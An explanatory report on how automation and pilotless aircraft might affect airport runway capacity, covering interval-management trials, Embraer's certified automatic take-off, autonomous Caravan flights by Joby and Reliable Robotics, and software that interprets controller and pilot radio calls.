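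Faster responses to controllers could help in the air. Arriving aircraft often fly past the airport in the opposite direction to landing until the controller tells them to turn back towards the runway. A crew that turns three seconds late flies about three seconds further out and needs about three more to come back, so it arrives about six seconds late. *Modeling the Impact of Communication and Human Uncertainties on Runway Capacity* (2025), a simulation study of arrivals merging onto the final approach, treats both communication and human behaviour as sources of such timing uncertainty.

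Even with the doubling, the gain is modest. Suppose response times have a standard deviation of 3 seconds and so contribute about 6 seconds to the example's 10-second standard deviation in arrival times. Independent errors combine as squares, so removing this contribution leaves √(10² − 6²) = 8 seconds and raises the rate from 38.5 to 39.9 landings an hour. This overestimates the gain, because controllers can correct some of the error later with speed instructions. A consistently slow response doesn't reduce the landing rate, because the controller can give the instruction earlier.

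A data link could send the instruction directly to the aircraft's systems, and the crew would press a button to accept it. This would remove the time spent on speech and the risk of a misheard number. Letting the aircraft act without the crew's acceptance would save a little more time, but the crew could no longer question a heading or altitude that looks wrong before the aircraft follows it.

On a runway with alternating landings and take-offs, the delay between a take-off clearance and the start of the take-off roll adds to each cycle. The 130-second cycle in the earlier example was counted from the start of the roll, so it left out this delay. If crews take 10 seconds to start rolling, the cycle is 140 seconds and the runway handles 51.4 flights an hour. Cutting the delay to 3 seconds would raise that to 54.1. A computer could not reduce the delay to zero, because jet engines need several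 seconds to reach take-off thrust. Automating the take-off itself does not necessarily save time. Embraer's system, for example, reduces the length of runway needed.

### Parallel runways and collision avoidance

Faster reactions could add the most capacity at airports with two parallel runways that are slightly too close together for independent landings in cloud. If an aircraft on one approach veers towards the other, a controller has to notice and radio the crew of the endangered aircraft, who then have to turn away. The runways must be far enough apart for this to happen in time.

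An aircraft that veers 30 degrees off course at 140 knots moves sideways at 70 knots, or 118 feet a second. Each second saved in responding therefore reduces the distance needed between parallel runways by 118 feet. A system that detected the deviation and turned the endangered aircraft eight seconds sooner would reduce that distance by about 950 feet. At an airport whose runways are slightly too close together, this could allow two independent streams of landings in cloud, with up to twice the landing rate of a single runway.

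Few airports are in exactly that position. San Francisco's parallel runways are 750 feet apart, a distance a veering aircraft would cross in just over six seconds, so even an instant response would leave little room to turn. Wake turbulence from the neighbouring approach is also a problem. The system would also have to avoid false alarms, since each one breaks off a landing. Both aircraft need the system because either could be the one that has to turn automatically, although the other only has to broadcast its position accurately. The pilots could remain on board and monitor the manoeuvre.

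Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is designed for pilots to begin responding within about five seconds of the first warning. Some Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically, which is faster and more consistent than relying on the pilot. But this does not make room for more flights, because controllers must apply the same separation whether or not an aircraft has the system. Regulators treat collision avoidance as a last resort for when separation fails. If they let controllers reduce separation because of the system, aircraft would need it more often and would have less protection when it failed.

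### Computer-coordinated airspace

Under a more ambitious proposal, computers would coordinate all the aircraft in an area. *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control* (Dhodapkar, Smidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates a version in which the aircraft coordinate among themselves. An aircraft that wants to enter a block of airspace requests the flight plans of those already inside and calculates a route that avoids them. A majority must approve its entry, and then every aircraft confirms that it has the same set of plans. If there is a conflict, the arriving aircraft first tries changing speed, then flies a holding pattern, and cannot enter if neither works.

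In tests with invented traffic, more than 96 per cent of entries succeeded with up to 160 aircraft. One controller typically manages far fewer, about 8 to 12, though the simulation divided its traffic among several blocks. With recorded traffic from New York's Kennedy airport, holding patterns were the most common way to resolve conflicts. This kind of coordination could reduce controllers' workload, but holding aircraft would still have to wait for a runway.

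The safety results are not good enough for real traffic. In one layout of the invented traffic, 160 aircraft had 40 near mid-air collisions. The protocol is meant never to admit two conflicting plans, but conflicts could still arise across the boundaries between blocks. Dhodapkar and colleagues also contradict themselves about the Kennedy traffic, first reporting that the coarsest division of the airspace produced the fewest near collisions and later that it produced the most. In one run with 80 aircraft, competing requests kept interrupting each other and the computation took 1,752 seconds, while most such runs took less than 200.

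This works only if every aircraft takes part or something on the ground represents those that cannot. A crew could stay on board and monitor an agreed route much as it monitors one that a controller has assigned. Dhodapkar and colleagues would also keep controllers in charge of policy.

### Why automatic landings in fog are slower

Autoland keeps an airport open in fog, but at a lower landing rate than in clear weather, because controllers have to protect the radio beam. An aircraft that has just left the runway may still be inside the protected area, so the next one has to stay further back.

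Suppose a landing aircraft needs 55 seconds to leave the runway and another 20 to leave the protected area, and the beam must be clear by the time the next aircraft is 2 nautical miles from touchdown. The next aircraft then needs 51 seconds to land. With the original 16.5-second buffer, the gap is 143 seconds and the runway handles 25.2 landings an hour. Halving σ would raise the rate only to 26.7. Aircraft also tend to taxi more slowly in fog, which would reduce the landing rate.

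A satellite-based landing system removes most of the beam problem because it has no localizer beam for taxiing aircraft to bend. A ground station at a precisely known position measures the errors in the satellite signals and broadcasts corrections, which the aircraft uses to calculate its own path to the runway. Without the extra 20 seconds, the example rate would rise to 29.3 landings an hour. If regulators also allowed the aircraft ahead to clear the runway as late as when the next one was 1 nautical mile away, the rate would reach 37, close to the clear-weather rate.

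The second step leaves less time to decide on a go-around. Satellite landings are also vulnerable to jamming and false signals, which can affect many aircraft at once. But the system works the same way whether or not a pilot is aboard.

### When only some aircraft have the equipment

Airlines would introduce any of this gradually. With interval management, only the following aircraft needs the spacing equipment, as long as the leader broadcasts its position, so the average gap falls in proportion to the share of aircraft that have it. If half of the arrivals in the example had a σ of 5 seconds and half had 10, the runway would handle 40.2 landings an hour, about midway between 38.5 (all at 10 seconds) and 42.2 (all at 5). When both aircraft in a pair must have the equipment, capacity rises more slowly, because with half the fleet equipped and the order random, only a quarter of the pairs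 would qualify.

Controllers also have to know which aircraft are equipped, or they have to leave the longer gap every time and the gain disappears. In the Phoenix trial, controllers' main screens did not mark the equipped aircraft until very late, and specialists had to be in the control room to help. At Dallas, only 2.28 per cent of American's A321 arrivals used the controller-initiated procedure. If the same share of arrivals used interval management in the runway example, it would add less than one-tenth of a landing an hour. Controllers told the FAA that an occasional special case could disrupt their routine in busy periods.

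Most American Airlines pilots had little chance to practise the procedure, because the airline had about 6,000 pilots qualified on its Airbus fleet at the end of the first year in Dallas. Phoenix crews sometimes received their first interval management clearance months after their training, which had consisted of bulletins, slides and basic videos.

Airlines may also prefer to wait for others to buy the equipment. At Dallas, aircraft that landed within 15 minutes of one using the new procedure also had shorter flights. An airline that pays for the equipment therefore shares the benefit with competitors that do not. Regulators could overcome this by requiring the equipment, or airports could give equipped aircraft priority at the busiest times.

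### Is human variability the bottleneck?

The separation minimum accounts for most of the time between landings in the original example, although supporters of autonomy sometimes argue that human variability is what limits runway capacity. Timing errors account for the other 16.5 of the 93.6 seconds, or 18 per cent. Real runways seem to have more slack. At Barcelona, actual gaps were 29 seconds longer than the minimum, which is equivalent to 36.7 landings an hour instead of 52.1. But some gaps had no aircraft ready to fill them, and neither a pilot nor a computer could have closed those.

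Some of the remaining error comes from pilots. In the Phoenix trial, some crews watched the current gap on the display and chose their own speeds to correct it, which increased their workload and could make the gap oscillate. The best evidence comes from operations in which controllers assigned a distance, because the FAA filtered those results only by how well crews followed the displayed speeds. Among crews that mostly followed them, 58 per cent finished within half a nautical mile of the assigned distance, compared with 40 per cent of the others. At the earlier measuring point, however, both groups had a standard deviation of 0.6 nautical miles.

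In NASA's 2017 flights, the pilots' main interface for spacing was a tablet computer, according to AINonline (2017). Swieringa and colleagues note that the prototype sent no data to the aircraft's certified systems, so the pilots had to enter each speed by hand. Sending the speed straight to the autopilot would remove that step. It would not always prevent errors from wind forecasts or from the leading aircraft's unexpected changes of speed, though a computer can correct these sooner than a person can.

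Heathrow's experience also suggests that human variability is not the main bottleneck. According to International Airport Review's *Air traffic control*, the airport's time-based spacing tool recovered an average of 44 flights a day without changing who flew the aircraft.

### Which gains require removing the pilot?

The table sorts the mechanisms by what they require. All the numbers except the Dallas figure come from the illustrative examples. The numbers are based on different starting conditions, so they cannot be added together.

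| Mechanism | Possible gain | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interval management | 38.5 to 42.2 landings an hour | Better automation with pilots aboard |
| Following traffic on a screen | 4 to 5 landings an hour, if Dallas could sustain its result | Pilots aboard, with a better display |
| Braking to a chosen exit | 46.8 to 49.6 landings an hour, where runway occupancy is the limit | Better automation with pilots aboard |
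| Faster response to clearances | 1.4 landings an hour, or 2.7 flights on a mixed runway | Data link and better automation with pilots aboard |
| Automatic turns on parallel approaches | Up to a second stream of landings at a few airports | Better automation with pilots aboard, on aircraft on both approaches |
| Automatic collision avoidance | None directly | Better automation with pilots aboard |
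| Computer-coordinated airspace | Less work for controllers; no demonstrated runway gain | Coordination of all aircraft |
| Satellite-based landing in fog | 25.2 to 29.3 landings an hour, or 37 with a later runway check | New equipment with pilots aboard |

None of these gains requires removing the pilot. The best argument that doing so would add more capacity is that a tightly coordinated system has to leave room for pilots to decline or override instructions. The system would still need some of that room without them, because a pilotless aircraft would also have to abandon an agreed plan if an engine failed or the runway was blocked. The extra capacity would come from whatever margin was needed only for unnecessary human interventions, and none of the trials measured that margin.

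Removing the pilot could also reduce capacity. In visual following and the Dallas procedure, the controller does not have to apply the normal minimum because a pilot accepts responsibility for the spacing. Without a pilot, the controller would have to apply that minimum again, unless regulators let a remote pilot or an automatic system take that responsibility.

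## How much of a flight can aircraft fly without a pilot?

Small aircraft have completed whole flights, from taxiing out to taxiing in, without anyone on board touching the controls. Airbus has automated the taxiing, take-off and landing of an airliner in tests. A pilot sat in the cockpit in almost all of these trials. In the trials with small aircraft, a second pilot on the ground made some of the decisions that a crew would normally make.

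### What the aircraft has to do

An aircraft without a pilot has to know where it is at every moment. Satellite navigation provides a position, but the signal can fail, so designers combine it with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and so track how far the aircraft has moved. Their errors grow quickly. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount b, then after t seconds:

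position error = ½ × b × t²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the aircraft half a metre off after 10 seconds, so inertial sensors could bridge a ten-second signal failure like the one in Singapore. After a minute, the aircraft is 18 metres off, which would put an A320's outer wheels at the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway.

Reliable Robotics, an American company that automates cargo aircraft, uses satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a radar altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. According to the magazine Aerospace America, the company is aiming for about 2,000 American airports that have a satellite-guided approach called LPV. Pilots normally follow LPV guidance down to about 200 feet at the lowest and then land by eye, so an automatic system needs other guidance for the last 200 feet.

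An aircraft's position does not show whether the runway is clear, so the aircraft needs forward-facing sensors or someone else has to check. On a normal 3-degree descent, an airliner at 200 feet is about 1,160 metres from touchdown, or 16 seconds away at 140 knots. At that distance, a vehicle 3 metres wide spans 0.15 degrees. A camera that spreads 4,000 pixels over 40 degrees would show it 15 pixels across, which is enough to detect something but perhaps not to identify it.

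If fog cut visibility to 200 metres, an aircraft would be less than three seconds from a vehicle on the runway when its camera first detected the vehicle. Cameras are therefore least useful in the weather in which airlines most need autoland. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, also loses range in fog, while radar works in fog but shows less detail. In fog, a pilotless aircraft would therefore depend on the controller to keep the runway clear, as crews do today.

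Flight control is the most mature function. Software compares the aircraft's speed, attitude and path with their targets many times a second and moves the controls to reduce the difference. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers already translate the pilots' inputs into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail, so a manufacturer can add functions largely in software. Older designs such as the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, have mechanical controls, so a company automating one has to add motors to move them.

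Taxiing requires more precise positioning than cruising. On a taxiway 15 metres wide, an A320 has about 3 metres to spare on each side of its main wheels. The aircraft also has to give way to vehicles and follow the controller's radio instructions, so either a person on the ground has to take those calls or software on the aircraft has to interpret speech.

Fixed rules, like the automatic go-around suggested for the Singapore case, can handle part of the decision whether to land. Embraer, the Brazilian manufacturer, already offers software that helps crews with another part. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes a system that keeps recalculating landing performance during the approach and after touchdown. If the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, the system alerts the crew, who still decide what to do.

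A diversion is harder to reduce to rules. Suppose an A320 is waiting to land with 3,600 kilograms of fuel. It needs 1,300 to reach its alternate airport and must land with 1,100 left. If it burns 2,400 an hour, it can wait for 30 minutes. Software can do this sum reliably. It is harder to judge whether a thunderstorm will move away within half an hour, or whether the alternate airport will run out of parking because too many other aircraft are about to divert there.

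### Automatic take-off on the Embraer E195-E2

Embraer has automated part of the take-off, which airline pilots otherwise fly by hand. On 30 November 2026, it announced that ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation regulator, had certified the Embraer Auto Takeoff System for the E195-E2, a regional jet. The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) reports that the company claims a world first but gave no date for entry into service. The FAA has only proposed conditions for approving the system, and European approval is also pending.

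To use Embraer's automatic take-off system, the pilots line the aircraft up on the runway, arm the system, and engage the autopilot and automatic thrust, FlightGlobal reported in 2024, when the system was still in development. It takes effect when they push the thrust levers to the take-off position. During the roll, the pilots keep the aircraft on the centreline with the rudder and nosewheel, according to the Dutch site Up in the Sky's *Deze Embraer kan straks zelf opstijgen* (2026). Automatic rudder commands help them, according to UA.News' *Brazil certifies automatic takeoff system for Embraer E195-E2*.

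The software lifts the nose at the speed where a pilot would normally pull back on the controls. It limits the angle at first to keep the tail from striking the runway, then raises the nose further once the aircraft is airborne. It also controls pitch and bank through the initial climb. The pilots make their usual call-outs but must not pull back, because that disengages the system.

Some headlines went well beyond this. New Atlas published *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff*, and GeekWeek's Polish headline, *Pierwszy taki samolot na świecie. Embraer E195-E2 startuje "bez pilota"*, says that the jet takes off "without a pilot". Both articles describe a crew that prepares the take-off, monitors it and can take over at any moment. Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* states that the aircraft cannot taxi to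 a runway and depart by itself. Luis Carlos Affonso, then Embraer's head of engineering, told FlightGlobal that the take-off system was "an automatic system, not an autonomous system". He was right, since the software carries out a fixed manoeuvre and the crew decides whether to begin or abandon the take-off.

The system is fail-passive, which means that after a single failure it disengages without a significant deviation. The pilot then flies the rest of the take-off by hand. According to GeekWeek, the fault does not force the crew to abandon the take-off. This matters because the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway above a speed that the crew calculates beforehand.

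Without a pilot, a fault in Embraer's automatic take-off system would cause it to disengage at well over 100 knots with nobody to lift the nose. A pilotless airliner would need a fail-operational version that could complete the take-off after a fault. The present system uses three flight-control computers and four air-data sensors, and Embraer says that it can cope with crosswinds and the loss of an engine, but the design relies on the pilots if the system itself fails. AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification* reports that ANAC evaluated the pilots' responses as well as the system during the tests.

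Embraer's main selling point is that the aircraft can carry more from short runways. Pilots lift the nose at slightly different moments and rates, so the calculated take-off distance has to allow for the variation. At 130 knots, an aircraft covers 67 metres a second, so saving one second would free 4.5 per cent of London City's runway, which is about 1,500 metres long.

A heavier aircraft has to reach a higher speed and accelerates more slowly, so take-off distance grows roughly with the square of weight. An aircraft that needs 4.5 per cent less runway can therefore take off about 2.2 per cent heavier. For a 50-tonne jet, this is about 1.1 tonnes. If the jet burns 4 kilograms of fuel per nautical mile, that much extra fuel would take it about 280 nautical miles further.

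These values are illustrative, but the result is consistent with Embraer's 2024 estimate of 250 to 500 nautical miles of extra range where the runway limits take-off weight, and about 350 from London City. The 2026 announcement included no figures. On a long runway, the aircraft can usually take off at full weight already, so the benefit disappears. At a congested airport with a short runway, each flight could carry more passengers, but the runway would not handle more flights.

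### Airbus's tests

Airbus had automated more of the take-off several years earlier, though only in tests. In December 2019, an A350-1000 test aircraft took off automatically at Toulouse, using cameras and image-recognition software to stay on the centreline. Embraer's pilots still do that steering themselves. The flight was part of the Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, which ended in 2020 after more than 500 test flights. Airbus used most of these flights, with test pilots aboard, to record video of runways for developing the software.

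Airbus continued the work in a project called DragonFly, which it presented in 2023. It tested automatic diversions for when the crew can no longer fly, landings guided by the aircraft's own sensors, and assistance with taxiing. If Embraer's claim to the first certified automatic take-off is correct, Airbus had not brought its own to market by the end of 2026. Regulators approve a system for particular aircraft and conditions, and the manufacturer has to show what happens when the system fails, which a successful demonstration flight does not do.

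### Joby's Caravan

The longest trials of automation from taxi to landing have used the Cessna Caravan. Joby Aviation acquired the automation system in 2024 when it bought Xwing's autonomy division. Joby's Caravan has sensors including radar, cameras and lidar, and software for avoiding obstacles and bad weather, according to New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*.

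During a US Air Force exercise in July 2025, the aircraft made daily flights around Hawaii while operators controlled it from Guam, nearly 4,000 miles away. A safety pilot was aboard every flight but did not have to intervene (Clouse, 2025, *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*, Air Force Research Laboratory).

Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025) reports a total of more than 7,000 miles in over 40 flight hours. Flying's *Joby Logs 7,000 Autonomous Miles in Military Exercise* mentions an ocean round trip of nearly 5,000 miles. If that trip is part of the total, about two-thirds of the distance was over open water, with little traffic and no runways. Joby and Reliable Robotics flew a similar distance, 6,600 miles, in a 2024 exercise in California, but split it into 47 missions,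 which gave the systems far more practice at taking off and landing.

From 7 to 14 September 2026, the Caravan flew 3,199 miles across the United States, from Concord, California, to the coast of North Carolina. It stopped in Phoenix, in Fort Worth and at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina.

A safety pilot was aboard Joby's autonomous flight across the United States but did not touch the controls. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) refers to "zero control inputs from its onboard safety pilot". BOL News' *Joby takes aviation technology across the U.S. with autonomous flight* opens with "a flight with no pilot", but mentions a safety pilot two sentences later. New Atlas writes that FAA rules required a pilot aboard, and that the aircraft flew under an experimental certificate for research and development.

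Joby probably contributed to the confusion by calling the flight "fully autonomous" in its title. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) mentions a monitoring pilot only "for select operations", but it also describes the arrangement as "supervised autonomy". That description is more accurate because a pilot on the ground is the pilot in command, can change the flight plan, and talks to controllers over the aircraft's radios.

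The crossing thus had two pilots, one in the cockpit and one on the ground up to 2,323 miles away. "Zero control inputs" shows that the safety pilot did not fly by hand, but not how often the remote pilot made a decision. Joby reports that the aircraft rerouted around thunderstorms in real time. This would count as autonomous if the software chose the new route, but not if the remote pilot chose it and sent it to the aircraft, and Joby's statements do not make clear which happened. Counting the remote pilot's changes to the flight plan would measure autonomy better than the distance flown does.

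### Reliable Robotics and Merlin

Reliable Robotics also uses the Caravan, and its system handles taxiing, take-off and landing. In 2023 a remote pilot controlled the aircraft on a short flight at Hollister, California, from the company's headquarters 50 miles away. According to the company's announcement, nobody was aboard, unlike on Joby's crossing.

Reliable nevertheless plans to sell a version with a pilot first. CzechCrunch's *Autonomní letectví zažívá boom*, which appeared after Joby's crossing, describes an autopilot that can start the engine, taxi, take off and land while a pilot in the cockpit directs it from a touch screen. According to the article, certification should come in 18 to 24 months, which would be in 2028, and the next stage, with the pilot on the ground, is at least three years away. The first operator will be Reliable's own cargo airline, based in Albuquerque.

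Merlin, a company founded in Boston in 2018, is working on larger aircraft. New Atlas' *Autonomous aviation system aims for pilot-free cargo aircraft* describes its system for cargo aircraft that normally have a crew of more than one. Merlin has tested its technology on five types of aircraft, including on commercial routes in Alaska and New Zealand. It plans to use the system first as a co-pilot beside a human safety pilot, then use the data from those flights to seek certification for flight without a pilot. Merlin and Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna aircraft, have presented a concept for an autonomous cargo version of the twin-engine SkyCourier. CzechCrunch reports that the designers are considering removing the cockpit to make room for freight.

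| | Aircraft | What the system does | Who is aboard | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embraer | E195-E2 regional jet | Lifts the nose and flies the initial climb | Normal crew of two | Brazil, November 2026 |
| Joby | Cessna Caravan | Taxis, takes off, cruises and lands under a remote pilot | Safety pilot on the 2025 exercise and the 2026 crossing | Experimental, for research |
| Reliable Robotics | Cessna Caravan | Taxis, takes off and lands | A pilot in the first product; nobody in a later one | Expected in 2028, with a pilot aboard |
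| Merlin | Large cargo aircraft; SkyCourier concept | Flies, avoids obstacles and answers controllers, by design | Safety pilot at first | Still seeking it |

The two companies differ most in how they use artificial intelligence. Merlin's system includes a language model that the company has trained to understand controllers and reply to them. A controller can correct a misheard number when the system reads it back, but this would not help if the system repeated an instruction correctly and then did something else.

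Reliable uses only conventional software for flight-critical functions. Brandon Suarez, one of its vice-presidents, told an industry forum that certifying AI was "basically a non-starter" for a start-up because there were no rules or standards for it. He added that he could not convince a regulator that software was correct if he could not explain what it was doing. Reliable does not need a language model because the remote pilot can handle spoken communication.

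Embraer's runway-overrun system shows that regulators can approve some uses of AI. According to ANAC, the system uses "frozen" neural networks, which do not keep learning in service, and the agency wrote a special condition to certify them. European regulators later approved the system too. But it only issues alerts, and a crew can ignore a false one. Letting a neural network interpret a clearance, with no pilot aboard to question the result, would require a much stronger case.

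### How close have the trials come to a busy hub?

No published account of these trials describes one at a congested hub at normal traffic rates. Joby presents its stop at Phoenix Deer Valley as proof that the aircraft can fit into dense traffic. Deer Valley is one of America's busiest airports for general aviation (mostly private flying and training), but Phoenix's airlines use a different airport. Most of Deer Valley's traffic is small aircraft that occupy the runway briefly, leave light wakes, and fly at speeds closer to the Caravan's.

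The flights in Hawaii probably came closer to the conditions at a congested airport. The Caravan landed at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam, which shares its runways with Honolulu's international airport. Neither Joby nor the Air Force reports how much traffic there was, or whether controllers gave the Caravan extra room. For the return half of its 2026 tour, Joby planned stops at larger airports, including Salt Lake City, an airline hub, and Louisville, where UPS has its main parcel-sorting centre. Joby's announcement doesn't include traffic rates for these stops either, and the tour also included displays on the ground.

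The number of flights is also small. Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours for its system. O'Hare's limit of 2,708 flights between 6am and midnight is about 150 an hour, or 400 in less than three hours. Even if safety pilots had never intervened in Joby's 400 flights, which Joby does not claim, the true rate could still be as high as one intervention in about 130 flights, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be four or five interventions a day at an airport with 600 daily landings.

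A Caravan would also be a poor guide to a hub's capacity. It weighs under 15 tonnes, so under the Barcelona rules it must stay 5 nautical miles behind an A320. If it flew its final approach at 100 knots, covering that distance would take three minutes. The planned gap between two jets in the earlier runway example was 93.6 seconds, so each Caravan would take up almost as much runway time as two jets, whether or not it had a pilot.

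## How would pilotless aircraft fit into a busy airport's traffic?

A pilotless aircraft at a busy airport would need a way to receive clearances and something to replace the crew's view out of the window. The view is harder to replace, because many American airports reach their highest landing rates by letting pilots judge the distance to other aircraft by eye.

### Clearances by voice

A tower controller talks to everyone on one radio frequency. If two people transmit at once, they block each other and somebody has to call again. To clear an aircraft to land, the controller gives its call sign, the runway and the words "cleared to land". The crew repeats the clearance, and the controller listens for mistakes.

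The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives exact timings for one such exchange, which preceded a collision between a landing jet and a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia airport on 22 March 2026. The fire crews first called the tower at 23:35:47, but another transmission blocked the call. They tried again 34 seconds later, and the controller answered 23 seconds after that. The controller gave permission to cross the runway 77 seconds after the first call, and the truck's crew read it back three seconds later. Conditions were bad that night, with one controller talking on two frequencies, but the exchange shows that waiting for a turn to speak can take much longer than speaking.

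Readbacks don't prevent every misunderstanding. On 7 October 2026, also at LaGuardia, a business jet took off while a Delta regional jet was approaching to land. The controller believed he had told the business jet's pilot to "line up and wait" on the runway, but the pilot disagreed, according to The Daily Beast's *Delta Jet Faces Terrifying Close Call After Disputed Takeoff*. The Delta crew went around, and flight-tracking data showed the two aircraft about 1,000 feet apart.

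### Replacing the pilot on the radio

The simplest replacement for an onboard pilot is a remote pilot who talks to controllers through the aircraft's radio, as Joby's does. Controllers could work as they do now, but a satellite link adds a delay. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal travels at least 72,000 kilometres between the aircraft and the ground station, which takes 0.24 seconds. The controller's call and the pilot's reply each make this trip, so the controller would wait about half a second longer for each reply, plus any processing time.

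The delay also makes blocked calls more likely. The remote pilot hears the frequency fall silent a quarter of a second late, and the reply takes another quarter of a second to go out. If other people start speaking at random, once every six seconds on average, there is an 8 per cent chance that someone starts during that half-second. A landline to a radio mast near the airport would avoid most of the delay, but neither arrangement helps if the link fails.

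Software could listen and reply instead. In *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately software can interpret pilots' radio calls at a small airport without a control tower. They gave 250 recorded calls to a speech-to-text model and passed the transcripts to a language model. Both models also received details of the airport's runways, a list of aircraft nearby and 50 labelled examples.

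| | With this background information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 34% | 61% |
| Correct aircraft identified | 94.8% | 63.6% |
| Correct intention identified | 82.8% | 32.8% |

The software got a third of the words wrong but still usually understood the call. An error in one call out of six would be far too many at a hub, although radio traffic there should be easier to interpret. Airline crews give a full flight number, while a private pilot may say only "Skyhawk", and hub controllers use more standard phrases. Even so, an airport with 600 landings a day and ten instructions for each would issue 6,000 instructions to arrivals alone. If one in a thousand were misunderstood, controllers would have to catch six errors a day by listening to readbacks.

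With digital messages, a pilotless aircraft would not need speech recognition. Controllers already use them for route clearances before departure and for aircraft in cruise. A message goes to one aircraft, nobody can talk over it, and it leaves a record. In the October dispute, software that required a coded take-off clearance could have kept the business jet where it was. Messages work less well for urgent instructions, because a controller can shout "stop" faster than they can select it from a menu.

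With private messages, pilots would also no longer hear when the controller has sent someone else onto their runway, as they can now on a shared frequency. To keep them informed, a digital system would have to copy each runway clearance to every aircraft that might use the runway.

### Detect and avoid

Even when a controller is keeping aircraft apart, pilots must look out for other traffic and avoid it. American rules call this "see and avoid". A pilotless aircraft would instead use "detect and avoid", in which sensors find other traffic and software steers the aircraft clear of it. Aircraft that broadcast their position are the easiest to find. To find the rest, the pilotless aircraft needs radar or cameras. The software projects both flight paths forward and estimates how close the two aircraft will come, and when.

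Two aircraft flying head-on at 140 knots each close a nautical mile in about 13 seconds. A sensor with a range of two nautical miles would give about 26 seconds' warning, during which the software has to confirm that the object is an aircraft, choose a manoeuvre and complete it.

When both aircraft broadcast their positions, a machine may spot the other aircraft better than a person can. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* reports simulations in which equipment that receives position broadcasts would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The NTSB wants the FAA to require such equipment, but the FAA has not indicated whether it will. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger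 flight safety near Washington* (2026), the FAA said in May that controllers near congested airports must now separate helicopters and aeroplanes by radar distance or altitude instead of relying on eyesight.

Fitting pilotless aircraft into traffic near a runway is difficult because aircraft there normally fly close together. Sangeetha and colleagues cite a proposed standard under which an autonomous aircraft would stay at least 1,500 feet from others in the airspace around an airport. Two aircraft landing side by side at San Francisco, where the parallel runways are half that distance apart, would violate the standard throughout their descent. Designers could lower the threshold near the airport, but the system would then have less time to act in a real emergency.

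### Visual approaches

A visual approach allows the crew to fly to the runway by sight, but it does not always make them responsible for separation. Howell, Tran and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating the impact of increasing Pilot-Applied Separation on Approach* that a crew who can see the airport but not the aircraft ahead may still be cleared for a visual approach, with the controller keeping the two aircraft apart. A pilotless aircraft could probably fly this type of approach using satellite navigation, but the controller would still have to apply the normal minimum separation.

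The extra capacity comes when the crew agrees to follow the aircraft ahead by sight, because no fixed distance then applies. Howell and colleagues list how often the weather allows full use of visual approaches at 38 American airports, from 56 per cent of hours at Houston Intercontinental to 99 per cent at Phoenix, with Chicago O'Hare at 62 per cent. These shares depend on weather thresholds that had not changed for years, and the researchers question whether those thresholds match what controllers actually do.

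A pilot who reports traffic in sight agrees to watch for it slowing down and to judge whether the gap is long enough for its wake, as well as to keep track of its distance. A camera or radar could measure that distance, perhaps more accurately than a pilot can, but would not replace the pilot's judgement. The on-screen following in the Dallas trial came closest to a procedure that a computer could fly. The display warns the crew if the gap shrinks to 1.4 nautical miles, but the pilots decide what gap is safe. For a pilotless aircraft, regulators would have to turn that judgement into a number or formula. This would be another separation minimum, and it would save capacity only if it were smaller than the present one.

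San Francisco shows how much landing capacity can depend on pilots seeing other aircraft. For runways less than 2,500 feet apart, the FAA's *Chapter 7. Visual* requires a crew to report seeing the aircraft ahead on the neighbouring approach, unless the controller provides another approved form of separation. This let San Francisco land aircraft side by side in good weather. On 31 March 2026, the FAA announced that it would permanently replace side-by-side landings with staggered ones once repaving work on another runway finished in October. Shieff (2026), in *San Francisco*, an article on a flight-operations website, says the change would cut landings from about 54 an hour to 36.

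A loss of 18 landings an hour is larger than most of the gains that better automation seems to offer, so an airport that relies on visual separation could lose more capacity by removing pilots than it gained from precise flying. But the FAA made its decision even though every airliner had two pilots, because it no longer considered the procedure safe enough. If regulators keep restricting visual separation, pilotless aircraft will be at less of a disadvantage.

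### Predicting other aircraft from their radio calls

At an airport without a tower, pilots announce their position and intentions, and work out among themselves who goes first. Sangeetha and colleagues tested whether software could use these calls to predict where an aircraft would be two minutes later. Their recordings came from Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport in Pennsylvania.

The language model turned each call into a label, such as landing on a particular runway or leaving to the north. A neural network then combined the label with the last 11 seconds of the aircraft's track to produce a spread of likely positions. The researchers drew ten guesses from this spread and measured the distance from the aircraft's true position to the nearest guess.

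In one week of data, the new system's average error was 0.49 kilometres, compared with 1.39 for TrajAirNet, an earlier system that did not use radio calls. The two systems also differ in other ways, so retraining the new one without the calls is a better test of the calls' effect. This raised its error by 0.60 kilometres, to about 1.1, which suggests that using the calls roughly halved the error.

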